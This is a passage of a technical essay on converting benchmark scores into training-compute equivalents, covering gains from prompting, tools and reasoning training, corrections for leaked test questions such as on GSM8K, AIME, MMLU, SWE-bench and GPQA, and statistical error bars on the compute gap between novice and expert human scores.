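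The slope is in an exponent, so errors in it have large effects. At 4 points per order of magnitude of compute, the same 8 points would count as a hundredfold gain.

### The 2023 survey of enhancements

Davidson and three co-authors sorted the methods into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise the work of one or more copies of a model), choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They took their figures from published papers and ran no experiments. The table gives some of their estimates.

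| Method | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | Prompting | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
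| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods improved scores by as much as a more than fivefold increase in pretraining compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, fivefold and twentyfold gains would add about 8 and 16 points.

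Many of the figures are lower bounds. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model given solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the examples improved performance by at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute (175/6.7).

Other choices push the estimates up. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain when a paper allowed several comparisons on a benchmark, and the inventors of a method tend to test it where it does well. A high gain can also mean that extra compute barely helps on that test. A straight line fitted to Google's PaLM models gave a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning on MATH and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high. They are so high because the calculation divides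 by the slope of the line, which is close to zero. The same problem produced the forecast of 10^35 parameters.

The chain-of-thought estimate also relies on the largest PaLM model, which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is. Repeating the calculation with Anthropic models whose training text better suited their size reduced the gain to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless. On MMLU the gain was 1.2, which would shift a crossing point by less than 0.1 OOMs.

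The survey also does not establish how much developers gain by combining methods. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, found too little data to forecast such gains and listed its reliance on an "ill-defined 'average task'" among its limitations.

### Reasoning training as a shift of the curve

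Reasoning training moves the compute curve to the left because a model needs less pretraining to reach a given score. Epoch AI estimated the size of this shift in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1-high, the o1 setting with the longest thinking. On GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

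The ninefold figure does not fit the straight line used for GPQA so far. At 12 points per OOM, nine times the compute adds 11 points, but GPT-4o scored 49% and o1 scored 77.3%. On the straight line, that rise of about 28 points would take 230 times the compute. (The 49% is for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Epoch AI used the November one, but a few points either way would not account for the difference.) For the gain to equal nine times the compute, the curve has to rise about 30 points per OOM between the two scores.

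Epoch AI's curve can be that steep because an S-shaped curve climbs fastest in the middle of its range, and because OpenAI's larger GPT models are mostly newer as well. The S-shaped curves through the Llama models give a rough check. The curve through Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B puts the gain from 49% to 77.3% at a factor of about 15. Starting the curve from Llama 3.1-70B instead raises that factor to about 740. So most of the disagreement is about the plain curve, and a published gain applies only to the curve it was calculated from. Applying the factor of 9 to the straight line would place o1 at about 60%, below the expert score that it actually exceeded.

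Epoch AI repeated the exercise on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude models, and found gains between 1 and 100, centred on about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking setting gained four times as much on a mock version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. The Claude estimates assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

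These numbers combine the effects of reasoning training itself and the longer thinking that it makes useful. Epoch AI found that each contributed about half of the gain in the Claude models. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, attributes most of the gain to longer thinking. Reasoning training let a model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and by the estimates Ord cites, 1,000 times more compute at the time of answering is equivalent to about 100 times more training compute. At that rate, chains 30 times longer are equivalent to 30^(2/3), or about 10, times more training compute, which is Epoch AI's central figure for the whole gain. The two splits are closer than they look, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor with extended thinking switched off, so some of the half that Epoch AI attributes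 to training comes from longer output.

Reasoning training also makes it harder to place models on the horizontal axis. Ord estimates that it raised o1's total training compute by only about 1%. In July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning, the main ingredient of reasoning training, as for pretraining. If the total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP counts both, Grok 4's pretraining took half of it, and the model's point on a pretraining curve belongs 0.3 OOMs further left.

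*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, rejects the whole conversion and lists reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". The objection is right where no amount of pretraining would produce the score. Davidson and colleagues gave no gain figure for many agent programs because a bare model cannot do the tasks at all, and Epoch AI concedes that a very large gain may describe a training run that would need more text than exists. The objection is weaker for GPQA, at least between the two human scores, since plain models had already reached 51% and were still improving with scale.

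### Whether elicitation changes the width

As with better algorithms, a gain of the same factor at every scale leaves the width unchanged. For gains that differ, write G_N for the gain at the novice score and G_E for the gain at the expert score:

new width = old width − log10(G_E / G_N)

The gain from prompting, tools, fine-tuning or reasoning training has to be measured as the compute saved at a fixed score. Davidson and colleagues point out that this can differ from the gain at a fixed amount of compute, which most papers report.

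The table applies the formula to GPQA, starting from the novice crossing of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the expert crossing of 1.4 × 10^27. The gains are illustrative.

| Gain at novice score | Gain at expert score | Novice crossing (FLOP) | Expert crossing (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 360 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 360 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 36 |
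| 30 | 3 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 3,600 |

Most studies find that larger or stronger models gain more from prompting and tools. In the work that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, chain of thought usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. *StyleBench* (2025) compared reasoning prompts across model sizes and found that prompts that make a model search through alternatives helped mainly on hard tasks such as AIME problems, and only with large models. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test about online discussion threads, chain of thought added 2.4 points on average across 18 models, but 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several other models gained little or did worse with it.

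The most careful evidence comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small models on human chess games, taught them to reason in sequences of moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised a given model's score by a roughly fixed number of points, and models pretrained on more data gained more. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across 14 stages of its pretraining. The pattern weakened on easy chess puzzles because the stronger models were close to the maximum score.

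These results suggest that elicitation narrows the width, but they measure gains in percentage points, which can be misleading. On the S-shaped curve through Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, a tenfold gain in effective compute adds 3 points to a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, 10 points at 10^24 and 23 points at 10^26. Small models near the guessing level would therefore seem to benefit less even if elicitation multiplied every model's effective compute by the same factor. The evidence from Shen and colleagues is also limited because their main pretraining runs stopped at 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 60,000 times below the novice crossing on GPQA.

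By contrast, the benefit of reasoning while answering shrank with model size in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025), which describes a method that trains models on written-out reasoning and then has them answer without it. On contest problems, such models with 4 billion parameters fell up to 37% behind models that wrote out their reasoning. With 32 billion, they came within 2% on two easier mathematics tests, though the larger models may simply have absorbed more of the benefit in training.

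Tools and agent programs may behave differently from reasoning. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue, without measuring it, that simple tools help less as models improve, while complex systems of agents can help strong models more. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluation group METR tried two commercial coding agents in place of its own. The author doubted that pairing OpenAI's Codex program with the model tuned for it would more than double the length of task the model could complete. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the limit on an agent's compute changes how fast the frontier appears to move, which could not happen if every model gained equally.

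On balance, reasoning methods probably narrow the novice-to-expert width, as long as the expert score is well below the test's ceiling. Nobody has measured how much they narrow it on GPQA. The narrowing may also vary by subject, since o1 improved on GPT-4o far more in physics than in biology. Reasoning training seems to help less where experts differ from novices mostly in how many facts they know.

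### Matching the conditions of people and models

GPQA's non-experts had web access and over half an hour per question, while many model runs, including those behind the compute curve, consisted of one prompt and one answer. This handicap raises the compute at which models reach both the novice and expert scores. On MATH, a model that is allowed to run code has an aid the students lacked, which could make the compute needed to match them look too low.

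Working time has no exact counterpart in a model, but one option is to match by cost. At GPQA's average pay of about $95 an hour, half an hour of a non-expert's work cost about $48, so a model could be given the same budget for each question. Equal thinking time is not a sensible target because models write much faster than people read.

Epoch AI's test of models on the cooperative card game Earthborne Rangers shows how to report scores with and without extra help. In the basic setting, the agents played repeatedly and kept their own notes. In the "max elicitation" setting, they also received Epoch AI's strategy guide, which contained all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, but the models still finished well below the expert's 20. If the guide had closed the gap, readers would have known that the basic setting understated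 the models' ability.

A measurer can apply the same approach to a compute curve:

1. Fix one setting for every model on the curve, with the same prompt, one attempt, no tools and the same limit on length. Fit reasoning-trained models separately, because mixing them in steepens the slope if they are also the largest.
2. Run a second setting with the strongest elicitation that the human conditions allow.
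3. State the human conditions beside each setting, including time, tools and number of attempts.
4. Read both crossing points from each curve, and report the gain at the novice score and the gain at the expert score as separate numbers.

The second setting differs by test, as in these examples.

| People tested | Their conditions | Matching setting for models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA's non-experts | Any website, no chatbot, over 30 minutes per question | Web search that blocks copies of the test, long thinking, one answer |
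| The students who took MATH problems | About three minutes per problem, by hand | No code or calculator, a short limit on thinking, one answer |
| The FrontierMath teams | Four or five people, web and code, about 12 minutes per problem | Web and code, several copies that may confer, one joint answer |

The number of attempts should be controlled as carefully as the tools. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. For those models, the gain measured on single attempts would therefore mostly disappear from a comparison that gave them 16 attempts and people one.

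A measurer who cannot run the models in a second setting can still divide the compute at both crossing points by 10, Epoch AI's central factor, and show the range for factors from 1 to 100. This does not correct the width between the points, so the measurer can note that the width is more likely too large than too small if the models used reasoning.

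## Correcting for leaked test questions

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well without being able to solve new questions of the same kind. Contamination therefore places the point where the curve crosses a human score at too little training compute. As with elicitation, dividing the points gained by the curve's slope gives the size of the error in OOMs. At GPQA Diamond's 12 points per OOM, 6 extra points shift the crossing point by half an OOM, or a factor of about 3.2 in training compute.

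The number of points that a leak adds also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model would answer a share t of unseen questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a share r of the test. Its inflation I comes only from memorised questions that it would otherwise have got wrong:

I = r × (1 − t)

Memorising a tenth of the answers raises a model's score by 7 points if its true score is 30%, but by 1 point if its true score is 90%. A strong model's score on an easy test can therefore show little sign of leaked questions even when its training data contained them.

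### New problems written to match old ones

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same type that people wrote without help from a language model. The new problems match the old ones in number of solution steps and size of answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were no harder.

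Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7% on the old problems to 35.7% on the new ones. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored within about 2 points of their old results, and some scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the strongest models' clean results. Leading developers may filter their training data more carefully, or strong models may be able to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. They leaned towards the second reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The formula also supports the second reason. GPT-4o scored 92.9% on the new problems, so memorising a tenth of the old test would have added only about 0.7 points, less than the standard error of the comparison. A clean result on GSM8K is thus weak evidence that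 the same model has not seen questions from a harder test such as GPQA.

Leaked text explains only part of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers also collected practice data resembling the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model did best on it. Comparing scores on old and new problems also captures these effects, so it is a better basis for a correction than searching for leaked text.

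### Old exams against new ones

Yearly exams provide new questions, so no one has to write imitations of the old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It adjusted for differences in difficulty using human percentiles to match scores across the two years, so a model should rank the same among students in both. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student competition.

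Ten to twenty percentage points are 1.5 to 3 of the AIME's 15 questions. If leaked questions inflated o1's score of 11.1 on the 2024 exams by that much, its true score would be 8.1 to 9.6, still well above the median qualifier's 5. The AIME has no published compute slope, but MATH Level 5 scores rise 17 points per order of magnitude of compute. On that test, the same inflation would equal 0.6 to 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 4 to 15 times as much compute.

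New exams can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 among the 30 on AIME 2025 and 1 on HMMT 2025, though most were easy and did not affect the overall results. With only 30 problems, a 10-point gap for a single model could also be due to chance, so the evidence for contamination comes from the number of models with a gap and from the contrast with HMMT.

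An exam is also no longer new for models trained after its release. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the 2025 AIME and the 33 problems of the February 2026 HMMT, which MathArena had transcribed and checked.

### Signs of recall on MMLU

MMLU has no yearly edition, so researchers look for signs that models have memorized its questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on nine questions from each subject. They hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to restore the missing text. A model that has never seen a question is unlikely to reproduce a wrong option word for word. The models did so for 14% of questions on average, ranging from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 21% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

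Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure is much higher, with 72.5% of questions showing signs of memorisation, because they also counted partial matches and the restoration of a single missing word in the question. That figure is too high. A fluent reader can often guess a missing word from its sentence, and wrong options tend to repeat words from the other options, so a guess can produce a partial match. Even some of the exact matches could be guesses, for options such as "none of the above".

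GPT-4o then reworded 100 questions, and the six models answered both versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with the new wording, and to 54.5% when descriptions replaced the names of people and things. MMLU scores rise 12 points per order of magnitude of compute between Chinchilla and GPT-4, so a 7-point inflation would equal 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4 times the compute.

The experiment is too weak to support that correction. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original wording, barely above guessing, but it scores above 70% on GPQA Diamond. Something probably went wrong in the prompting or in reading its answers. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. Replacing a name with a description also adds a step to the question, which could lower scores even if a model had memorised nothing. GPT-4o itself did no worse on the reworded questions than on the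 originals.

Another option is to use a rebuilt version of MMLU. Reddy and Karmakar report that scores fall and rankings change on MMLU-CF, a strictly decontaminated version. Some of that fall may come from harder questions. MMLU-CF and MMLU-Redux would also each need their own human scores before they could be used to find a crossing point.

Other checks look for signs that a model has seen a test but don't measure how this affects its scores. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a statistical contamination check to four small models and found signs of exposure on 26% to 71% of MATH samples, depending on the model, and none on a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave three frontier models the first 35% of long questions and asked them to write the rest. It found no strong evidence of memorisation,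 even when the prompt named the exam and year. But the models usually did not attempt a faithful continuation, so this result is weak evidence that they had not seen the questions.

### Coding tasks and GPQA questions in 2026

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identifier.

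The audit also found that at least 59.4% (about 82) of the 138 tasks it examined were flawed. Many of their hidden tests check for details that the description never mentions, such as a particular function name. Knowing the original fix helps greatly with such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used release notes to identify a parameter that the description did not explicitly require.

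If recall explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI did not estimate the inflation or the share of leaked tasks, so this figure is only a rough guide. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

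*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on GPQA. It tested four base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it answered. The paper counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with every option and the correct answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

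Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set in this way (about 155 of its 448 questions), along with 6.9% of MMLU and 80.1% of GSM8K. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced no GPQA questions and at most 0.5% of MMLU, though a model can have seen a test without reproducing it.

A leak of that size could make comparisons between models and GPQA's human scores misleading. A model that had memorised 34.6% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 51%, above the non-experts' 30% on the main set. With the same leak, a model with a true score of 57% would match the experts' 72%. At the slope for Diamond, those 15 points correspond to a 17-fold increase in compute (1.2 OOMs). These estimates are upper limits, because a model that can write out a question in one setting may not use that memory when answering it in another.

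Qin and colleagues propose a corrected score that counts every leaked question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowers ERNIE's score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. The correction is too harsh for estimating where a model's curve crosses a human score, since the model could probably have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE solved about 86% of the problems that it did not reproduce, which were 19.9% of the total. If it would have solved the leaked problems at the same rate, leakage inflated its score by about 5 points instead of 74. The inflation could be larger if ERNIE had memorised problems that it did not write out.

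### How leakage changes the width

The compute width depends on whether leakage inflates scores equally at the novice and expert marks. With I_N and I_E for the inflation at each mark and b for the slope,

measured width = true width − (I_E − I_N) / b

The table applies this to GPQA's 34% and 65%, with an illustrative clean curve that rises 12 points per OOM.

| Pattern of leakage | Inflation at novice score | Inflation at expert score | Measured width | Measured ratio |
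|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.6 OOMs | 380 |
| Same points for every model | 6 | 6 | 2.6 OOMs | 380 |
| Larger models memorise more | 2 | 6 | 2.3 OOMs | 180 |
| Every model memorises a tenth of the answers | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 OOMs | 740 |

Equal gains at both marks leave the width unchanged, as with elicitation. If larger models gain more, the curve becomes steeper and the width looks too small. In the last row, all models memorise the same share of the test. Weaker models then gain more points because they had more wrong answers to replace, so the width looks too large.

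The GSM1k results mostly show weaker models gaining more. The table gives the gap, in points, between scores on old and new problems for the smallest and largest base or chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested in each of seven families. They ran every model with two prompts.

| Family | Smaller model | Gap, standard / alternative prompt | Larger model | Gap, standard / alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
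| Yi-Chat | 6B | 8.0 / 5.8 | 34B | 3.5 / 2.2 |
| Xwin-Math | 7B | 6.0 / 3.3 | 70B | 3.4 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 5.4 / 1.3 | 70B | 1.1 / −3.4 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B | 3.5 / 1.3 | 8x22B | 2.0 / 0.2 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 2.5 / 1.4 | 70B | 0.8 / −1.3 |
| Gemma | 2B | 1.5 / 1.6 | 7B | 4.3 / 3.6 |
| CodeLlama | 7B | −0.7 / 2.7 | 70B | 2.4 / 3.7 |

The smaller model has the larger gap in five of the seven families, and in every family the same model has the larger gap with both prompts. The individual gaps have standard errors of roughly 1 to 2 points and change with the prompt. With the standard prompt, the slope for Llama 3 is 30 points per OOM on the old problems and 34 on the new ones. A width measured on GSM8K with the two Llama 3 models would therefore be about 14% too large.

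Controlled experiments show that larger models can also gain more from leaked test questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Larger models benefited more at any given number of copies. Accuracy stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. The whole gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers.

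This result is hard to apply to large models. A hundred copies make up about 2% of the training text of the largest model in the experiment, far more than an accidental leak would contribute to trillions of tokens. Extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect, and larger models lost their advantage more readily. A much smaller leak may be enough to raise scores on multiple-choice tests. In *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test item raised accuracy on three benchmarks, two of them multiple-choice, but mostly did not help on unseen items.

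Leakage can't always be converted into compute. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each level of contamination to the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the test's text. Almost all the models trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than the clean curve would reach with any amount of training compute, so the leak's effect on loss has no finite equivalent in compute. Dividing points by a slope makes sense only for accuracy, and only where clean models can reach the same score.

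For GPQA and MMLU, leakage probably depends more on a model's release date than on its size. Meta released Llama 2-70B in July 2023, four months before GPQA came out, so it cannot have trained on the published test. Llama 3.1-405B came out eight months after GPQA. If, for illustration, 3 of its 51 points came from leaked questions, the slope between the two models would fall from 15.6 to 13.8 points per OOM, and the width between 34% and 65% would grow from 2.0 to 2.3 OOMs. When the largest models on a curve are also the newest, leakage is therefore more likely to make the width too small than too large.

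### A procedure for a measurer

1. Compare the training cutoff of each model with the date when the questions first appeared online. For MMLU and MATH, that is often earlier than the benchmark's release, because the questions came from existing exams and practice material.
2. Obtain questions newer than the latest cutoff on the curve, either from a new exam year or by writing matched problems. Have people from the same novice and expert groups answer them, or use human percentiles to adjust for difficulty.
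3. Score every model on both versions with the same prompt and report the gap with its standard error. At a score of 50%, two versions of 198 questions each, the size of GPQA Diamond, give a standard error of 5 points, so a 6-point inflation would be easy to miss. With about 1,200 questions each, it is 2 points.
4. Fit a curve to each version and report both pairs of crossing points, with the inflation at the novice and expert scores as separate numbers.
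5. If no clean version exists, treat each crossing point as a lower bound on the compute needed, since leaked answers raise scores and so bring the crossing forward. The width has no such bound, because leakage can widen or narrow it.

The fifth step applies to the GPQA crossing points. The novice crossing of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP lies between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B, which came out after the test. If leaked questions added 2 of Llama 3-70B's 38 points, the crossing would move to about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

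## Putting error bars on crossing points and on the gap

The 2.6 OOMs between GPQA's non-experts and experts is an estimate calculated from uncertain inputs. The human scores come from a limited number of people and questions, and there is often more than one defensible score to choose from. The models' scores vary from run to run, and their training compute is partly guesswork. The slope is fitted to about twenty scattered points, and the expert crossing usually lies beyond the last of them. Expressing each error in OOMs shows which matter most.

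### From points to OOMs

A human score H crosses a straight compute curve at log10(C) = (H − a) / b, so an error of e points in H shifts the crossing point by e / b orders of magnitude.

The width W = (E − N) / b can be wrong because of either human score or because of the slope:

1. An error of e points in E or N changes W by e / b.
2. A small error d in the slope changes W by about −W × d / b. A slope that is 10% too steep therefore makes the width about 10% too small.
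3. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up. Writing σ for a standard error, this gives

variance of W ≈ (σ_E² + σ_N²) / b² + W² × (σ_b / b)²

This approximation is the delta method. For GPQA, suppose the standard errors are 5 points for the expert score, 3 points for the novice score and 3 points per OOM for the slope.

| Source | Calculation | Variance in OOMs² |
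|---|---|---|
| Expert score, 65 ± 5 | 5² / 12² | 0.17 |
| Novice score, 34 ± 3 | 3² / 12² | 0.06 |
| Slope, 12 ± 3 | 2.58² × (3 / 12)² | 0.42 |
| Total | | 0.65 |

The square root of 0.65 is 0.8, so the width is 2.6 ± 0.8 OOMs, or a compute ratio between about 60 and 2,500. Almost two-thirds of the variance comes from the slope. Measuring the human scores perfectly would cut the error from 0.8 to 0.65 OOMs, while measuring the slope perfectly would cut it to 0.5.

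### How large the errors in the inputs are

An error of 3 points per OOM in the slope is realistic. A straight line through the 20 models in Epoch AI's GPQA table that have a compute estimate rises by 10.8 points per OOM, with a standard error of 3.2. The models typically lie 8.4 points off that line. Chance in the test results accounts for only a tenth of the variance around the line, because the spread that Epoch AI lists for each score is about 2.6 points. Most of the scatter must come from differences in training recipes and errors in the compute estimates, so adding more families of models with known compute would improve the slope estimate far more than retesting the same models.

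Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The variance of a score then has two parts, one from which questions happened to be on the test and one from the model's varying answers to the same question. Repeating the test shrinks only the second part. If question difficulty is spread evenly, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the split on a coding benchmark and found that 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, came from differences between tasks, so repetition could remove at most 5% to 41%.

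A small benchmark also makes it harder to detect differences between models. One of Miller's examples uses a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, two models' scores must differ by 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, or by 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. At GPQA's slope, those gaps correspond to 1.1 and 0.6 OOMs of compute.

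The human scores have a similar problem. If every answer on GPQA's 546 extended questions were independent, the 65% and 34% would each have a standard error of at most about 2 points. But each person answered several questions, and a strong chemist raises the score on all of them. Miller handles related questions with the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how correlated the answers within a group are. It was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.10 and 1.88 times on two other tests. The same range would put GPQA's human standard errors between 2.2 and 6.2 points, so the 5 and 3 used above are plausible. GPQA's experts and non-experts also answered the same questions, so some of the error from the choice of questions cancels in the gap between their scores.

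Few studies report how much of the uncertainty comes from the human participants. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) is an exception. It tested five computer science students and 22 models on 37 questions about detective cases from a board game. The study used the bootstrap, which draws new random samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each. The table shows the 95% intervals for two models' percentiles among humans.

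| What they resampled | GPT-5 (estimate: 98th) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53rd) |
|---|---|---|
| The five people | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| The 37 questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Five runs of the model | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

With only five people, GPT-4.1's percentile could be almost anything. The point where a model matches the average human score is easier to estimate, because it requires only the average of the five players' scores. That average has a standard error of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. The choice of questions adds 0.15 to the error in a model's score, and variation between runs adds 0.08. Recruiting more people and writing more questions would therefore help about equally, and either would help more than running the models again.

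### Eighteen and eight out of twenty

The MATH dataset has two human scores, 18 and 8 correct answers out of 20. For the medallist, who scored 18, the usual 95% interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution.

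The Wilson intervals for the two MATH scores are wide. I convert them to OOMs of compute below, using the MATH Level 5 slope of 17 points per OOM.

| Participant | Score | Wilson 95% interval | Range of the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-time olympiad gold medallist | 90% | 70–97% | 1.2 OOMs lower to 0.4 higher |
| Doctoral student who dislikes mathematics | 40% | 22–61% | 1.1 OOMs lower to 1.3 higher |

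The novice interval spans 2.3 OOMs, a factor of about 200 in compute. Combining the two intervals puts the gap between the participants at 21 to 70 points, so the width of 2.9 OOMs could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.1 even if the slope were exactly right. Giving both participants the same 20 problems would at best reduce the standard error of the width from 0.76 to 0.66 OOMs, and only if the medallist solved all eight problems the student solved.

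These intervals show how the same two people might score on other MATH problems, but not how another medallist or student would score, which can't be estimated from one person per group. They also don't account for the mismatch between the Level 5 slope and scores from all five levels.

### Fieller's method and the limits of the approximation

The delta method breaks down when the slope is uncertain, because dividing by a number that might be close to zero can produce an enormous result. The statistician Edgar Fieller solved this problem for ratios in general. Instead of calculating W and putting an error bar on it, his method tests every candidate width w. If w is the true width, then E − N − w × b should be zero apart from random error. The 95% interval contains every w for which

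|E − N − w × b| ≤ 1.96 × √(σ_E² + σ_N² + w² × σ_b²)

With the GPQA figures and a candidate width of 1 OOM, the left side is 19 points and the right side is 1.96 × 6.6 = 12.9, so the data rule out 1 OOM. At 5 OOMs, the left side is 29 and the right side is 31.5, so that width remains possible. The full interval runs from 1.4 to 5.4 OOMs. The delta method gives 1.0 to 4.2, which includes widths below 1.4 that the data rule out and omits widths above 4.2 that remain possible. The full interval extends further above the estimate than below it because lowering the slope by 3 points changes the width more than raising it by 3 points.

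von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show the method as a picture. Put the slope on the horizontal axis and the gap in points on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the estimate to represent the errors in both. Every line from the origin through the ellipse is a possible width, and the two lines that just touch its edges are the limits. If the ellipse touches the vertical axis, a slope of zero is possible and the width has no upper limit. If it contains the origin, the data rule out no width at all.

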